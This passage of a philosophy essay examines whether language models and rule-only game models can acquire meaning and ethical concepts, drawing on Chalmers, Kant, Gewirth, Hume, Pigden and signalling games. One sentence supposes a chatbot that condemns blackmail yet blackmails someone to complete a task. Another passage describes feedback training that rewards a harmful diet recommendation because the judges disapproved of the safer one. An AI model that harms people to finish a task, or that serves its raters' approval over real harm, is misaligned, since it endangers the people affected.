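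An example from electronics makes this objection even stronger. A logic gate whose output voltage is high only when both inputs are high computes "and" if engineers treat high voltage as "true". If they treat low voltage as "true", the same gate computes "or", because its output is low whenever at least one input is low.

A defender of roles can reply that a thinker doesn't only combine claims, but also accepts some of them, draws conclusions from them and acts on them. If a system relies on the claims it marks with high voltage and ignores the rest, which voltage means "true" is no longer arbitrary. This reply seems to work for "and". Even *The Vector Grounding Problem*, which rejects roles as a general theory of meaning, allows that they may be enough for logical words. The reply is less convincing for "dog", because all the connections between "dog", "cat", "barks" and "chases" can stay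 in place while the words swap what they stand for.

Many inferentialists therefore include perception and action in a word's role. *Meaning and understanding in large language models* (2023) notes that even inferentialism requires some interaction with the world. People say "this is a cat" because they see one, and then act on it, such as by letting the cat in. This helps to tie the word to cats, but it also means that a model trained only on text has just the part of the role that links words to other words, without the perception and action.

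For ethical words, the link to action matters most. On Pock and colleagues' account, someone who recognises cruelty but sees no reason to refrain from it could still have the whole concept. On an account that includes action, that person lacks an essential part of it. The same applies to a chatbot that condemns blackmail whenever asked about it but then blackmails someone to complete a task.

Piantadosi and Hill's argument depends on human concepts having produced the training data, whereas in Othello the rules produced it. If meaning is a role, a model trained on that data could still acquire the roles that the rules define. To tell whether a move traps any discs, a network has to check whether, in one direction or another, there are both opposing discs and one of the player's own behind them. This takes something that works like "and" and something that works like "or", so the network might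 have a little logical meaning without having any words.

A model trained on the rules of whist might even learn a trace of ethical meaning. In whist, a player who holds a card of the suit led must play one, even when another card would win the trick. The model could represent this "must", which resembles duty in ruling out options that would benefit the person choosing. Piantadosi and Hill see no sharp line between meaningless and meaningful concepts, so on their view this resemblance would give the model's concept some ethical meaning. But the "must" in whist has no connection to blame, excuses or apologies, and it lacks the open-ended exceptions that moral duties have.

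### Thinkers without senses

In *Does Thought Require Sensory Grounding?*, Chalmers (2024) asks whether a being could think if it had never been able to sense anything, including its own body. He calls such a being a pure thinker. The eleventh-century philosopher Avicenna imagined a similar case, a man created floating in space with his eyes covered and his limbs not touching. Avicenna thought the man would be certain that he existed, but not that he had a body. The floating man is not quite a pure thinker, because he could see if someone uncovered his eyes.

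Chalmers begins with a system that thinks only about arithmetic. It judges that one plus one is two and goes on to prove that there are infinitely many primes. We can conceive of this system without obvious contradiction, and he argues that we should therefore accept it as possible unless we find a reason not to. The table shows which concepts he thinks a pure thinker could have, and what changes if it can also understand and produce language.

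| Concepts | Pure thinker | With language |
|---|---|---|
| "Two", "and", "therefore" | Yes | Yes |
| "I", "think", "judge" | Yes | Yes |
| "Object", "cause", "law", "truth" | Yes | Yes |
| Barack Obama, water | Only through a description | Yes, through other people's use of the words |
| "This" and "that" | At most for its own thoughts | Also for words it receives |
| "Red", "loud", "painful" | Only partly | Only partly, though it can use the words knowledgeably |
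| "Walking", "dancing" | Only partly | Only partly |
| Space | Only mathematically, it seems | Much the same |

A pure thinker could use these concepts to form theories about the world outside it. It could suppose that another thinker exists, that something causes its thoughts, or that certain quantities obey a particular law. Chalmers calls such thoughts structural. They describe how things relate to each other, but not what it is like to encounter them.

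In a well-known thought experiment, Mary has spent her life in a black-and-white room and has learned everything about the physics of colour without seeing any colour. A pure thinker could understand "red" only as well as she does.

Language adds most to a pure thinker's concepts of particular things. After reading several sentences about Obama, a pure thinker could think about him, just as people think about someone they know only from newspapers, because the use of his name traces back to him. Chalmers imagines two physically identical thinkers, one on Earth and one on a planet where the rivers contain a different liquid that people there also call "water". Each thinker's word "water" refers to the liquid on its own planet.

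Researchers disagree about whether a language model can borrow reference in this way. Mandelkern and Linzen (2024) argue that interacting with a community of speakers is enough. For example, someone who has read only the false statement that Peano proved the incompleteness of arithmetic still refers to Peano when repeating it, and so is wrong about him. Hattiangadi and Schoubye answer with Saul Kripke's example of a person who hears the name "Napoleon" and gives it to a pet aardvark. That person is no longer using the name to refer to the emperor. On their view, borrowing a name requires intending to use it as others do, and language models have no such intentions. Mandelkern and Linzen reply that the intention would have to be very slight, since many speakers could not put it into words, and that nobody has shown that models lack it.

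The main objection to the possibility of pure thinkers is that every concept might depend partly on the senses. The psychologist Lawrence Barsalou and the philosopher Jesse Prinz have argued that all human concepts do, even mathematical ones. Chalmers replies that the evidence favours sensory involvement in some human concepts but not all, and that mathematical concepts are the clearest exception. Findings about humans also would not show what is possible for other thinkers, and Barsalou allows that AI systems might have concepts without a sensory basis.

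Newman's argument is another difficulty because it applies to any thought that *some* quantities fit *some* pattern. Chalmers's list helps to avoid this because it includes "cause" and "law", and an arbitrary pairing of kettles with shoes is not a law. But this leaves open how "cause" gets its own meaning. Chalmers suggests that such concepts get their content largely from their role inside the thinker, which brings back the problem of the AND gate. He could add that a pure thinker able to observe its own mind would have direct contact with at least some causes, since it would notice one thought leading to another.

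### Could a pure thinker understand "wrong"?

Chalmers does not discuss ethical concepts, and his list does not settle where they belong. They could be structural, like "cause", or partly sensory, like "painful".

Some moral theories suggest that "wrong" is structural. On one such theory, an act is wrong if nobody could justify it to everyone it affects. This definition refers to thinkers, decisions and justification, but not to sensations. Chalmers allows that a pure thinker could have concepts of other thinkers, judging and deciding. If it could also form the concept of a reason to decide one way rather than another, it could fully understand "wrong". It might conclude that deceiving another thinker, if one existed, would be wrong. But it would not know about burns, hunger or loneliness, so it would miss most of the ways people can wrong each other.

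Suppose instead that nobody can fully understand "wrong" without understanding pain. A pure thinker would then only partly understand "wrong". Language would help it learn which acts people condemn and the reasons they give, but not what pain is like. A test might not reveal this gap. Chalmers suggests that if Mary were an ideal reasoner, she might already be able to answer any question about red before leaving her room. Similarly, an ideal system trained on text might answer every moral question correctly and still not fully understand "wrong".

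Such a gap might make little practical difference for "red", but it could make a big difference for pain if people learn that pain is bad by feeling it. The system would know that people avoid pain and condemn those who inflict it, but it would have to rely on their testimony that pain matters.

Having the idea of harm probably doesn't require having felt physical pain. Some people are born unable to feel it, and they still understand that torture is wrong. They do feel fear and grief, so the requirement might be some experience of suffering in general. But Chalmers counts desiring as a kind of thinking, so a pure thinker could want things and fail to get them. If failing to get what one wants is enough for the idea of harm, a pure thinker could have that idea without any sensation.

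The answer may also differ from one ethical word to another. "Owed" looks largely structural. To know that Ann owes Ben a favour, one needs to know who did or promised what for whom, and that this gives Ann a reason to act. "Cruel" is different, because its central cases involve making someone suffer and either enjoying it or not caring. A being with no idea of suffering could learn that cruelty is wrong without knowing what cruelty is.

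Chalmers's argument concerns what a being without senses could think. It therefore removes one reason for denying that a rule-only model could understand "wrong", but gives no reason to expect that training on rules would lead the model to that understanding. Learning to predict Othello moves may require something like "if" and "or", but it doesn't require a concept of other thinkers or of what one could justify to them. If "wrong" is structural, a rule-only model would have to arrive at it through reflection that its training didn't require. If "wrong" depends on suffering, reflection would give the model only part of the concept.

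### Content from selection

In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Dimitri Coelho Mollo and Raphaël Millière still require an internal state to connect to something outside the system, but argue that training can provide the connection. They borrow an account of function from the philosophy of biology. Hearts pump blood and also make a thumping noise, but only pumping is their function, because pumping explains why animals with hearts survived and reproduced.

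On their view, an internal state represents something if it carries information about that thing, as smoke carries information about fire, and if evolution, learning or training preserved the state because it carried that information. The second condition explains how a state can be mistaken. Smoke without fire is not an error, because smoke does not have the function of indicating fire. But some neurons in the visual cortex have the function of detecting edges, so they misrepresent what is there when they fire at an optical illusion where there is no edge.

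The information can reach a system indirectly. Most people have never been near enriched uranium, yet they can think about it because others have told them about it. A text-pretrained model receives information about uranium in much the same way. This is also why Coelho Mollo and Millière think a camera or a robotic body is neither necessary nor sufficient. A model trained to match pictures with captions may never need to represent anything beyond the pictures and captions.

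Their account applies most clearly to networks trained on game moves. Othello-GPT has internal states that match the squares of the board and affect its predictions. Training preserved those states because information about the board helps to predict legal moves, so both conditions hold. In a 2026 summary of their paper, Coelho Mollo and Millière call such models the most plausible case of prediction alone giving content to a network's states. They add that this content may not match human concepts. For instance, a network may sort discs into "mine" and "yours" instead of black and white.

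The account also answers the puzzle about the corners of the board. A network can't distinguish a1 from h8, but on this view its training history settles which corner a state is about. For Othello-GPT, the corner is on a simulated board, because a computer generated its games. If researchers trained the same network on identical records of games between people, its states could be about squares on real boards.

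The account predicts that a rule-only model has content only about what affects its success in training. Wojciech Kryszak, in a comment on the same summary, imagined a game on an enlarged chessboard in which White's pieces end up in the shape of a heart. He asked whether a model could tell from the moves that the players had become more likely to marry. A model trained only on legal moves could represent every piece correctly and still miss the heart, because the shape never affected which moves were legal.

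Suppose the payoffs in the story of the two villages were real and the network's only reward was the number of children who survived in its own village. Training would favour states that carry information about those children, but not states that track deaths in the other village, because those deaths would not affect the reward. Even if developers added those deaths to the reward, the network would represent how many children died, but not that letting them die was wrong.

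Training on human feedback is more promising. In one common method, people compare two responses to the same request, and training makes the model more likely to produce responses like the one they preferred. Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that if people prefer accurate responses, training selects internal states because they carry information about the world. They think the same applies to harmlessness, because avoiding harm requires sensitivity to what a response might cause. A model trained this way could therefore have states that are about harm.

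The model could also have states that are only about what the judges dislike. If a response recommends a diet that damages the kidneys, and the judges, not knowing this, prefer it to a safer one, training will reward the harmful response. When harm and disapproval differ, training follows disapproval, which suggests that the states have the function of tracking disapproval. Coelho Mollo and Millière think general worries about which of several contents a state really has are misguided, because they treat content as part of a scientific explanation of what a system does. On that approach, one would have to check whether the model avoids harms that its judges would have missed.

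The philosopher Jumbly Grindrod objects that feedback training is too small a part of a model's development to determine whether the model has meaning, since models are already impressive before that training begins. Coelho Mollo and Millière reply that being impressive and having content are separate matters. Many simple animals have internal states that represent things, and a complex system could produce impressive results without representing anything.

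A harder problem for their account is that it allows two identical networks to differ in content. They imagine an untrained network that, by chance, starts with the same parameters as a trained one. It would give the same responses, but they accept that its states would not represent anything, because no training had selected them. They also consider two networks that happen to end up with the same parameters, one trained only to predict text and the other also trained with feedback. The first network's states would lack whatever content the second's owed to the feedback.

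Their reason is that only a history of selection makes some responses successes and others failures. In ethics, this view has the same problem that the causal theory had in the story of the two villages. If the two networks were asked to help with a poisoning, both would refuse in the same words and from the same internal causes, yet perhaps only one would have states about harm. Coelho Mollo and Millière do not claim that having such states is understanding, so they can accept this result. But it follows that a network can have states about harm without grasping why harm matters any better than its identical twin does.

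## Whether ethical conclusions can be reached by reasoning alone

On the theories of meaning in the last two sections, any ethical content in a system would come from its data, its training history or its contact with the world. Rationalists in ethics hold that anyone who reasons well enough can work out the basic principles of morality by reasoning alone, much as Chalmers's thinker without senses could prove that there are infinitely many primes. If they are right, training on proofs and games might lead a system towards ethics by making it better at reasoning.

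### Three routes from reason to morality

Immanuel Kant proposed a test for plans of action in 1785. A person states what they intend to do and why, imagines that everyone acts on the same plan, and asks whether the plan could still work and whether they could want to live in that world. One of Kant's examples is a man who needs money and considers promising to repay a loan, knowing that he can't. If everyone in need did this, nobody would believe such promises, and he could not get a loan by making one. His plan therefore works only if other people don't follow it, and one can reach this conclusion without assuming that lying is wrong.

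A player in the Prisoner's Dilemma could apply Kant's test, which asks whether a plan would still work if everyone adopted it, using only the table of payoffs. If she plans to defect in order to get 5, the plan fails, because nobody gets 5 when everyone defects. If she plans to defect in order to avoid getting 0, the plan passes, because nobody gets 0 when everyone defects. So the result depends on her reason for defecting. Kant could reply that she can't want a world where everyone gets 1 when everyone could have 3, but then the answer depends on what she wants as well as on what is possible. The test also seems to reject harmless plans, such as shopping on Tuesday mornings because the shops are quiet, which would fail if everyone did it.

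Kant's test applies to a description of a plan, and a system in a closed setting can describe its plans only in that setting's terms. A learner that has only the payoffs can form the same plans, for the same reasons, in the parlour game and in the two villages. The test would therefore give it the same result for keeping points as for keeping medicine.

In *Freedom and Reason* (1963), R. M. Hare argued that the meaning of the word "ought" has two logical features. Someone who says that a person ought to do something must say the same about anyone in a relevantly similar position, and someone who sincerely accepts "I ought to do it" also accepts the instruction "Let me do it". In his example, A owes money to B, B owes money to C, and the law lets creditors send debtors to prison. If B judges that he ought to have A imprisoned, he must also judge that C ought to have him imprisoned, and so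 accept the instruction "Let C put me in prison". B doesn't want that, so he has to give up his judgement about A.

Hare accepted that the argument depends not only on logic but also on B's not wanting to go to prison. A fanatic who hated debtors enough to accept prison for himself could keep the judgement without contradicting himself. B can also escape the argument more easily, by having A imprisoned and making no claim about what he ought to do.

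A rule-only model is like B when he keeps silent. It has no word with the two features Hare described, so nothing in its training commits it to treating like cases alike. A text-pretrained model does use "ought", and one can check whether it applies the word to both sides of a case. But Hare's argument would change the model's judgement only if there were something the model did not want to happen to itself.

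Alan Gewirth, an American philosopher, tried to close B's way out. He argued that anyone who acts at all must accept a moral principle, whether or not they care to use moral words. Each agent has to reason as follows:

1. I act voluntarily for a purpose that I have chosen.
2. I therefore regard this purpose as good, in the sense that I value it.
3. I need freedom and well-being to achieve any purpose whatsoever.
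4. I must therefore regard my freedom and well-being as necessary goods.
5. I therefore have a right to them, which means that other people ought not to interfere with them.
6. The same reasoning applies to every agent, so every agent has this right.

Many philosophers doubt the step from 4 to 5. Two shipwrecked sailors may each need the only plank to survive, and so to pursue any purpose at all. Each could try to get it without thinking that the other has a duty to let go.

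### What the computer-checked proof assumes

Gewirth's argument is unusual in ethics because a computer has checked a version of it. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller (2018), in *Formalisation and Evaluation of Alan Gewirth's Proof*, wrote it out in Isabelle, a proof assistant similar to Lean. They report in *Harnessing Higher-Order (Meta-)Logic to Represent and Reason with Complex Ethical Theories* (2019) that a laptop can verify the whole proof in under a second. Isabelle accepts a step only if it follows from the stated axioms and definitions, so every assumption in the formal version is explicit. The nine axioms about agents and their rights are given here in plain words.

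| Axiom | Non-logical words | Contains "ought"? |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Whoever is an agent is one from every agent's perspective. | agent | No |
| 2. If someone acts on a purpose, it is good for them. | acts on a purpose, good | No |
| 3. If a purpose is good for someone, whatever they need for it is good for them too. | good, needs | No |
| 4. If something is possible, it ought to be so, on condition that it is good for someone by definition. | good | Yes |
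| 5. Everyone needs freedom and well-being for every purpose. | needs, freedom and well-being | No |
| 6. Anyone could have freedom and well-being. | freedom and well-being | No |
| 7. Anyone could lack them. | freedom and well-being | No |
| 8. If something ought to be so, it ought to be possible. | none, unless "ought" is one | Yes |
| 9. Someone interferes with a thing exactly when it is not possible in the actual circumstances. | interferes | No |

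Eight of the nine axioms contain words whose meaning logic does not fix. The exception, axiom 8, contains only "ought", "possible" and logical vocabulary, and philosophers disagree about whether "ought" is a logical word. Fuenmayor and Benzmüller had to add several of the axioms, including 1, 4, 8 and 9, because Gewirth's stated premises were not enough to prove his conclusion.

The ethical conclusion depends mainly on axiom 4, which derives an "ought" from claims about what is possible and what is good for someone. Axiom 8 only derives one "ought" from another. Without axiom 4, the conclusion no longer follows, because the other eight axioms can all be true even if nothing is obligatory. In that case people would still act, value their purposes and need their freedom, but nobody would have a right to anything.

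The same axiom also contains the step that the two sailors question. In the formal language, "good" specifies whose good it is, but "ought" does not specify who has the obligation. Axiom 4 therefore allows the inference from "this is good for me" to "this ought to be so". Fuenmayor and Benzmüller kept the axiom as weak as they could by restricting it to things that are good for an agent by definition. Without that restriction, a burglar's need for a dark street would be a reason to conclude that the street ought to be dark.

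Axiom 9 is odd in a different way, because it implies that whenever something is impossible, somebody is interfering with it. If an avalanche makes it impossible for a climber to be well, the axiom implies that some individual has interfered with her well-being. The proof relies on this link to get from "it ought to be possible for me to have freedom and well-being" to "nobody ought to interfere with them".

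Fuenmayor and Benzmüller also used a program that searches for small examples in which all the axioms are true. It found one with a single individual and two possible situations, which shows that the axioms do not contradict one another. Consistency is a weak requirement, though, since a theory on which only redheads have rights could also meet it.

András Kornai has proposed using Gewirth's principle to limit what a very capable AI would do. A machine that saw itself and human beings as agents would have to respect human rights or contradict itself. But in Isabelle, "acts on a purpose" is a bare symbol, and nothing in the proof determines whether it applies to a person, a wolf or AlphaZero. If AlphaZero counts as an agent whose purpose is to win, so does the chess program it plays against, and playing chess largely involves interfering with the opponent's plans. Gewirth would probably deny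 that AlphaZero acts voluntarily for a purpose it has chosen. That seems right, but we reach that conclusion by thinking about what "voluntarily" means, not from the proof.

### From "is" to "ought"

David Hume noticed a gap of this kind in the eighteenth century. He complained that writers on morality begin with claims about what is or is not the case, concerning God or human affairs, and then suddenly start saying what ought to be done. In *Logic and the Autonomy of Ethics*, Pigden (1989) gives the example that "God commands me to do this" does not imply "I ought to do this". To make the argument valid, we have to add "If God commands me to do something, I ought to do it", which is already a moral principle. Hume's point seems to be that deduction only brings out what the premises contain, so a conclusion about what ought to be done needs a premise of the same kind.

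In 1949, the logician Arthur Prior defended the view that ethical conclusions cannot be derived from non-ethical premises, but he attacked it in 1960. His best-known counterexample starts from the premise that tea-drinking is common in England. It follows that either the English commonly drink tea or every New Zealander ought to be shot, because an "either–or" statement is true whenever one of its halves is. This conclusion contains an "ought" even though the premise is not about morality.

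If one denies that this conclusion is a moral statement, Prior has a second argument. He takes the same "either–or" statement as a premise and adds that tea-drinking is *not* common in England. It follows that all New Zealanders ought to be shot, which is certainly a moral statement. So the first argument derives a moral conclusion from non-moral premises if the "either–or" statement is moral, and the second does if it isn't.

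Pigden replied that these arguments are valid, but that the first would be valid whatever "ought" meant. He tested this by replacing the moral phrase with an arbitrary one. The table shows the result for three of Prior's examples.

| Premise | Prior's conclusion | After the replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Tea-drinking is common in England. | Tea-drinking is common in England, or every New Zealander ought to be shot. | Tea-drinking is common in England, or every New Zealander is a hedgehog. |
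| No man is over 20 feet tall. | No man over 20 feet tall ought to sit in an ordinary chair. | No man over 20 feet tall is a hedgehog. |
| Undertakers are church officers. | If church officers ought to be reverent, undertakers ought to be reverent. | If church officers are hedgehogs, undertakers are hedgehogs. |

The new conclusions follow just as well as the old ones. A review of the recent book *Barriers to Entailment* in *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* points out that the first argument would also work if its claim about New Zealanders were that they ought to be praised and pampered, so an argument like that can't help anyone decide how to treat them.

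The third example is harder, because the moral phrase occurs twice. If we replace only one occurrence, we get "If church officers are hedgehogs, undertakers ought to be reverent", which does not follow. Prior took this to show that the argument's validity depends on the phrase. Pigden answered that we should replace a repeated word everywhere it occurs, as logicians normally do, and that the argument then stays valid.

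He proved that whenever the conclusion of a valid argument contains a descriptive or moral word that does not occur in the premises, we can replace that word throughout the conclusion with any other word of the same grammatical type, and the argument will still be valid. To see why, suppose that replacing "ought to be shot" with "is a hedgehog" made the argument invalid. Then some interpretation of the words would make the premises true and the new conclusion false. If we keep that interpretation but let "ought to be shot" mean what "is a hedgehog" means in it, the premises are still true, because they do not contain the phrase, but the original conclusion is now false. The original argument was therefore invalid, contrary to what we assumed.

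This applies the earlier relabelling argument to a single word. It also deals with Prior's second argument, in which "ought" already appears in a premise.

The proof assumes that logic does not fix the meaning of "ought". Some systems of deontic logic, the logic of obligation, treat "ought" as a logical word. In the standard system, "It ought to be that it rains or does not rain" follows from any premise. Pigden thinks such principles are nonsense and that "ought" has no logic of its own. Even "ought implies can" is open to dispute, since Martin Luther believed that God's law forbids acts that people cannot avoid, a view that may be wrong but is not self-contradictory.

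A later result by Gerhard Schurz covers many deontic logics as well. Pigden explains in *Hume on Is and Ought* that it applies to any such logic without bridge principles, which are principles where the same statement occurs both inside and outside the scope of "ought". In these logics, if non-moral premises led to a conclusion about a duty to smite the godless, they would lead equally well to one about a duty to smite the godly. The Gewirth proof can support freedom in particular because its Axiom 4 is a bridge principle, which starts from something being possible and concludes that the same thing is obligatory.

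Pigden doesn't think the gap shows anything special about ethics, since no one can deduce anything substantial about hedgehogs from premises that don't mention them, either. *Grounding the Autonomy of Ethics* goes further and argues that the thesis that matters is that ethical facts never hold entirely because of non-ethical ones. This thesis is not about logic, and Pigden's theorem neither supports nor undermines it.

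### The "ought" in the rules of a game

Sellars's material inferences are good because of what their words mean, not because of their logical form. In 1964 John Searle, who later devised the Chinese room thought experiment, argued that an inference of this kind leads from a promise to an obligation. On his account, anyone who knows what a promise is knows that if Smith promised to pay Jones, then Smith ought to pay him, other things being equal.

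Games provide similar examples. If Magnus Carlsen has just put Viswanathan Anand in check, Anand ought to move his king, block the attack or take the attacking piece. Pigden accepts this inference but says it shows only that Anand ought to do so *according to the rules of chess*. He argues that Searle's conclusion has the same limit, and illustrates this with duelling. In 1829 the Duke of Wellington challenged Lord Winchelsea, who had accused him of plotting against English liberties. By the rules of duelling, Winchelsea ought to have apologised or fought. The philosopher William Godwin understood those rules but thought that duelling was murder. He also thought that a promise, as such, creates no obligation, which is an eccentric opinion but doesn't show that he misunderstood the word "promise".

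Searle replied that obligations require consent, and Winchelsea had never agreed to the rules of duelling. But many people believe they have duties to their parents, which they never agreed to either.

If Pigden is right, a rule-only model could learn every "ought" in its setting and still have no moral one. A chess model may represent that a player in check has to respond. To infer a moral duty from that, it would need the premise that people ought to follow the rules of games they play, which the rules of chess do not include. That premise isn't always true either, since a parent who abandons a game because a child has fallen downstairs does nothing wrong.

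### What deduction leaves open

Pigden's theorem is about deduction, in which true premises guarantee a true conclusion. *Barriers to entailment* compares Hume's gap with limits that hardly anyone disputes. For instance, no set of particular cases entails a universal claim, and no facts about the past entail anything about the future. In *How to prove Hume's Law*, Gillian Russell (2022) derives a version of Hume's claim and several of these other limits from one general theorem. People still have good reason to expect the sun to rise tomorrow, because they can generalise from what they have seen and accept some risk of being wrong.

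Rustling leaves and small droppings don't entail that there is a hedgehog in the garden, but a gardener who has seen hedgehogs leave such traces before can reasonably conclude that there is one. Similarly, a child who has heard adults call many different acts cruel can learn to recognise cruelty in a new form. The theorem doesn't rule this out, because the child isn't deducing anything and the examples already contain the word "cruel".

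A text-pretrained model has many such examples to learn from, while a rule-only model has none. But a model can learn to represent things that are absent from its training data. Othello-GPT, for example, learned to track which discs belong to which player. So Pigden's theorem does not prove that a rule-only model could never form an ethical concept.

The concept of cruelty doesn't help a network learn Othello. Ethical concepts might be useful in a setting where many players meet repeatedly, if keeping track of who has treated whom fairly helps a player do well.

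Some developers rely on deduction but supply the ethics themselves. In *Automated argument adjudication to solve ethical problems in multi-agent environments*, Bringsjord, Govindarajulu and Giancola (2021) set out four steps for building a moral machine. The first is to choose an ethical theory, such as utilitarianism or one based on divine commands. A theorem prover then works out what the theory requires, and later steps build this reasoning into a robot. The prover would derive the requirements of a cruel theory as accurately as those of a kind one, so making it more powerful would not make the robot more ethical.

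### Whether anyone could write ethics down

John McDowell argued in *Virtue and Reason* (1979) that ethics cannot be stated in principles and premises, although both the rationalists and the logicians who oppose them treat it as if it can. On his view, a kind person notices what a situation calls for rather than consulting a rule about kindness. He thought that however carefully someone wrote a code, following it mechanically would eventually be plainly wrong in some case.

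McDowell used an example from Ludwig Wittgenstein to answer the objection that, without a rule behind them, the kind person's judgements would just be a series of unconnected reactions. A teacher has taught a pupil to continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8. The pupil continues correctly to 1,000, then writes 1,004, 1,008, 1,012 and insists that this is going on in the same way. The numbers up to 1,000 fit both "add 2" and "add 2 up to 1,000 and 4 after that". The teacher can explain further, but the pupil might misunderstand the explanation as well. People agree about how to continue because they share training and natural reactions, and no formula can replace these, since a formula also has to be applied. McDowell reasoned that if even arithmetic depends on such agreement, the lack of a formula for kindness doesn't make judgements about kindness arbitrary.

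Jonathan Dancy, the best-known defender of moral particularism, attacked moral rules on different grounds. He argued that a fact that counts in favour of an act in one case may count for nothing, or even against it, in another. Having borrowed a book from someone is normally a reason to return it to her, but not if you learn that she stole it from a library. Similarly, the fact that cooperating in a Prisoner's Dilemma raises the other player's payoff by three or four is an excellent reason to cooperate when the payoffs are children's lives, but no reason at all in the parlour game, where letting the other side win would spoil the fun.

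These cases show that simple moral rules have exceptions, but a rule can include its exceptions, as in "Return what you borrow, unless the lender stole it." Dancy has to show that no list of exceptions could ever be complete. Frank Jackson, Philip Pettit and Michael Smith argued in 2000 that the exceptions must form some pattern, because people learn words like "cruel" from a limited number of examples and then largely agree about new cases.

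Neural networks show how both sides could be partly right. A trained network can follow a pattern that nobody knows how to put into words. If a network matched the verdicts of good judges in every new case, its billions of parameters would amount to a code for ethics, but no one could read a principle from them. Dancy and McDowell could therefore be right that no list of sentences captures ethics, and a machine could still learn it. McDowell might answer that agreement so far proves little, since Wittgenstein's pupil agreed with the teacher up to 1,000. But that is equally true of people, and we still trust them.

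Badea and Artus (2021), in *Morality, Machines, and the Interpretation Problem*, apply Wittgenstein's argument to machines. They argue that a machine can always find a reading of its instructions that is correct in a sense but that its makers would reject. A machine told to make people happy might paralyse their faces into smiles. A more exact instruction would also need interpreting, so they conclude that we interpret rules by values that lie outside the rules.

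Their best illustration comes from American football. Players discovered that they could link arms in a V shape in front of the ball carrier and charge down the field. This "flying wedge" was legal and very effective, but it was also dangerous and dull to watch, so rule-makers banned it. The rules had never required a game to be safe or show skill, but people had cared about these things all along and changed the rules to protect them.

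Badea and Artus also say that nobody could have deduced the Sicilian Defence, a popular chess opening, from the rules of chess. This is a poor comparison for values, because whether an opening wins games depends on the rules alone. AlphaZero started with only those rules and arrived at the Sicilian Defence through self-play. A similar system trained on early American football might well have discovered the flying wedge, but it would have kept using it, because its score would not reflect injuries or bored spectators. Self-play can reveal surprising things that the rules allow, but not which of them people would want to forbid.

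Badea and Artus regard game-playing programs as harmless as long as they stay inside their games, and expect the danger to grow as a system gains more influence over the world. Much of this difference comes from the program that scores the game. When a model proposes an Othello move, the scoring program accepts or rejects it, and no question remains about what the rule meant. Wittgenstein's pupil would lose points for writing 1,004 after 1,000 and learn to write 1,002. Outside such settings, people have to correct the system. Seo and Thorson, in *Computation, Rule Following, and Ethics in AIs*, distinguish a falling stone, which merely behaves in accordance with a law, from someone who follows a rule and can therefore make a mistake. They argue that what counts as a mistake depends on a community that uses the rule, and for many ethical rules there is no agreement about which community that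 is.

On this view, a model trained only on rules lacks both information about ethics and the training that teaches people to apply ethical concepts to new cases, because nobody has ever corrected it for being unkind. Human writing contains many such corrections, in the form of rebukes, excuses and arguments over hard cases, and a text-pretrained model has learned to predict them. McDowell's account suggests that this is better material for learning ethics than any list of principles. It doesn't guarantee success, because a model could predict how people correct one another very well and still not change its own behaviour when corrected.

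## The view that ethical norms arise from repeated interaction

Some philosophers and social scientists think norms began when people dealt with one another repeatedly, rewarding and punishing each other's conduct, and the habits that worked survived. On this view, people neither deduced that they ought to keep promises nor met to decide what words mean. A chess program never meets anyone who objects to its conduct, but several players in a closed setting can reward and punish one another. If this view is right, a game with several players might produce both meaning and morality even if its rules mention neither.

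### How a signal gets its meaning

In 1969 David Lewis asked how people could settle on a meaning without already sharing a language. *Signals* (Skyrms 2008) presents Lewis's answer as a game with a sender and a receiver. One of several states occurs at random, and only the sender sees which. The sender then chooses a signal, which has no meaning at the start. The receiver sees the signal and chooses an act, and both earn a payoff if the act suits the state.

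The Philosophers' Magazine illustrates this with Robert Newman, the sexton of the Old North Church in Boston, who can see whether the British are invading by land or by sea and wants to warn the colonists. He can hang one lantern or two, and the colonists can defend the road or the shore. One lantern for land and two for sea would work perfectly, and so would the reverse. Lewis called each of these arrangements a signalling system. Skyrms points out that if Newman and the colonists both swap the signals, every payoff stays the same, which is why the meaning is purely a matter of convention.

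Lewis explained why such an arrangement lasts once people have it. Skyrms asked how people could reach one without planning, and used a very simple kind of learning. The sexton has one urn for land and one for sea, each with balls marked "one lantern" and "two lanterns". The colonists have one urn for each signal, each with balls marked "road" and "shore". Each side draws a ball from the urn that fits the occasion, acts on it and puts it back. After a success, each side adds another ball with the same marking to the urn it used.

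Say every urn starts with one ball of each kind. The first invasion comes by land, the sexton happens to draw "one lantern", and the colonists happen to draw "road". That is a success, so the sexton's land urn now has two balls for one lantern and one for two lanterns, and the colonists' one-lantern urn has two balls for the road and one for the shore. If the next invasion also comes by land, the chance of success is

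(2/3 × 2/3) + (1/3 × 1/2) = 11/18,

or about 61%, up from 50%. If it comes by sea, the chance falls to (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 1/2) = 5/12, or about 42%. But at sea two lanterns now succeed half the time and one lantern only a third of the time, so successful warnings about the sea will mostly add balls for two lanterns. One lucky guess has started to push both sides towards the same code. Skyrms cites a proof that in this game, with two equally likely states, the learners end up with a signalling system with probability one.

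Learners fail more often in games with more states. Barrett (2006) found that with more than two states, they can get stuck on a partial code, in which one signal stands for several states. In the simulations, 9.6% of runs failed with three states, 21.9% with four and 59.4% with eight. Learners fail less often when they learn from failures as well as successes. Learners of this kind also have trouble with signals made of parts. Someone who understands "red house" and "blue door" can work out "red door", but according to *Compositional Understanding in Signaling Games* (2025), the standard learners coordinate without keeping the information that each part of a message carries. The paper also constructs learners that do keep it.

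The sexton hangs up a lantern because he has seen troops, so his signal, unlike the tokens in a list of Othello moves, is linked to something outside the exchange of signals. In a computer simulation, though, the "troops" are a number that a program picked at random, and the signal is about that number. Two simulated players can develop a signal for any state of their world that affects their payoffs, but for nothing else.

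Skyrms distinguishes the information a signal carries about what state the sender saw from the information it carries about what the receiver will do. In Lewis's example, one lantern carries both, because it is hung when troops are on the road, and colonists who see it march out to meet them. The word "cruel" is a little like this, since it describes an act and also counts against doing it. But Lewis's two players want exactly the same thing, so the colonists never have a motive to ignore the lantern, whereas people need moral words most when their interests conflict.

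### Cooperation under threat

Players' interests conflict in the Prisoner's Dilemma, and a player who moves only once does better by defecting. Around 1980 the political scientist Robert Axelrod studied what happens when the same players meet repeatedly. He invited researchers to submit programs for the repeated game and made every program play every other. The winner was Tit for Tat, a very short program from Anatol Rapoport, which cooperates in the first round and then copies the other player's last move. Axelrod published the results and held a second, larger tournament, which Tit for Tat also won. Tit for Tat can never outscore its opponent in a single match, because it never defects first. It won on total points because it settled into cooperation with many of the other programs, while more aggressive programs lowered each other's scores.

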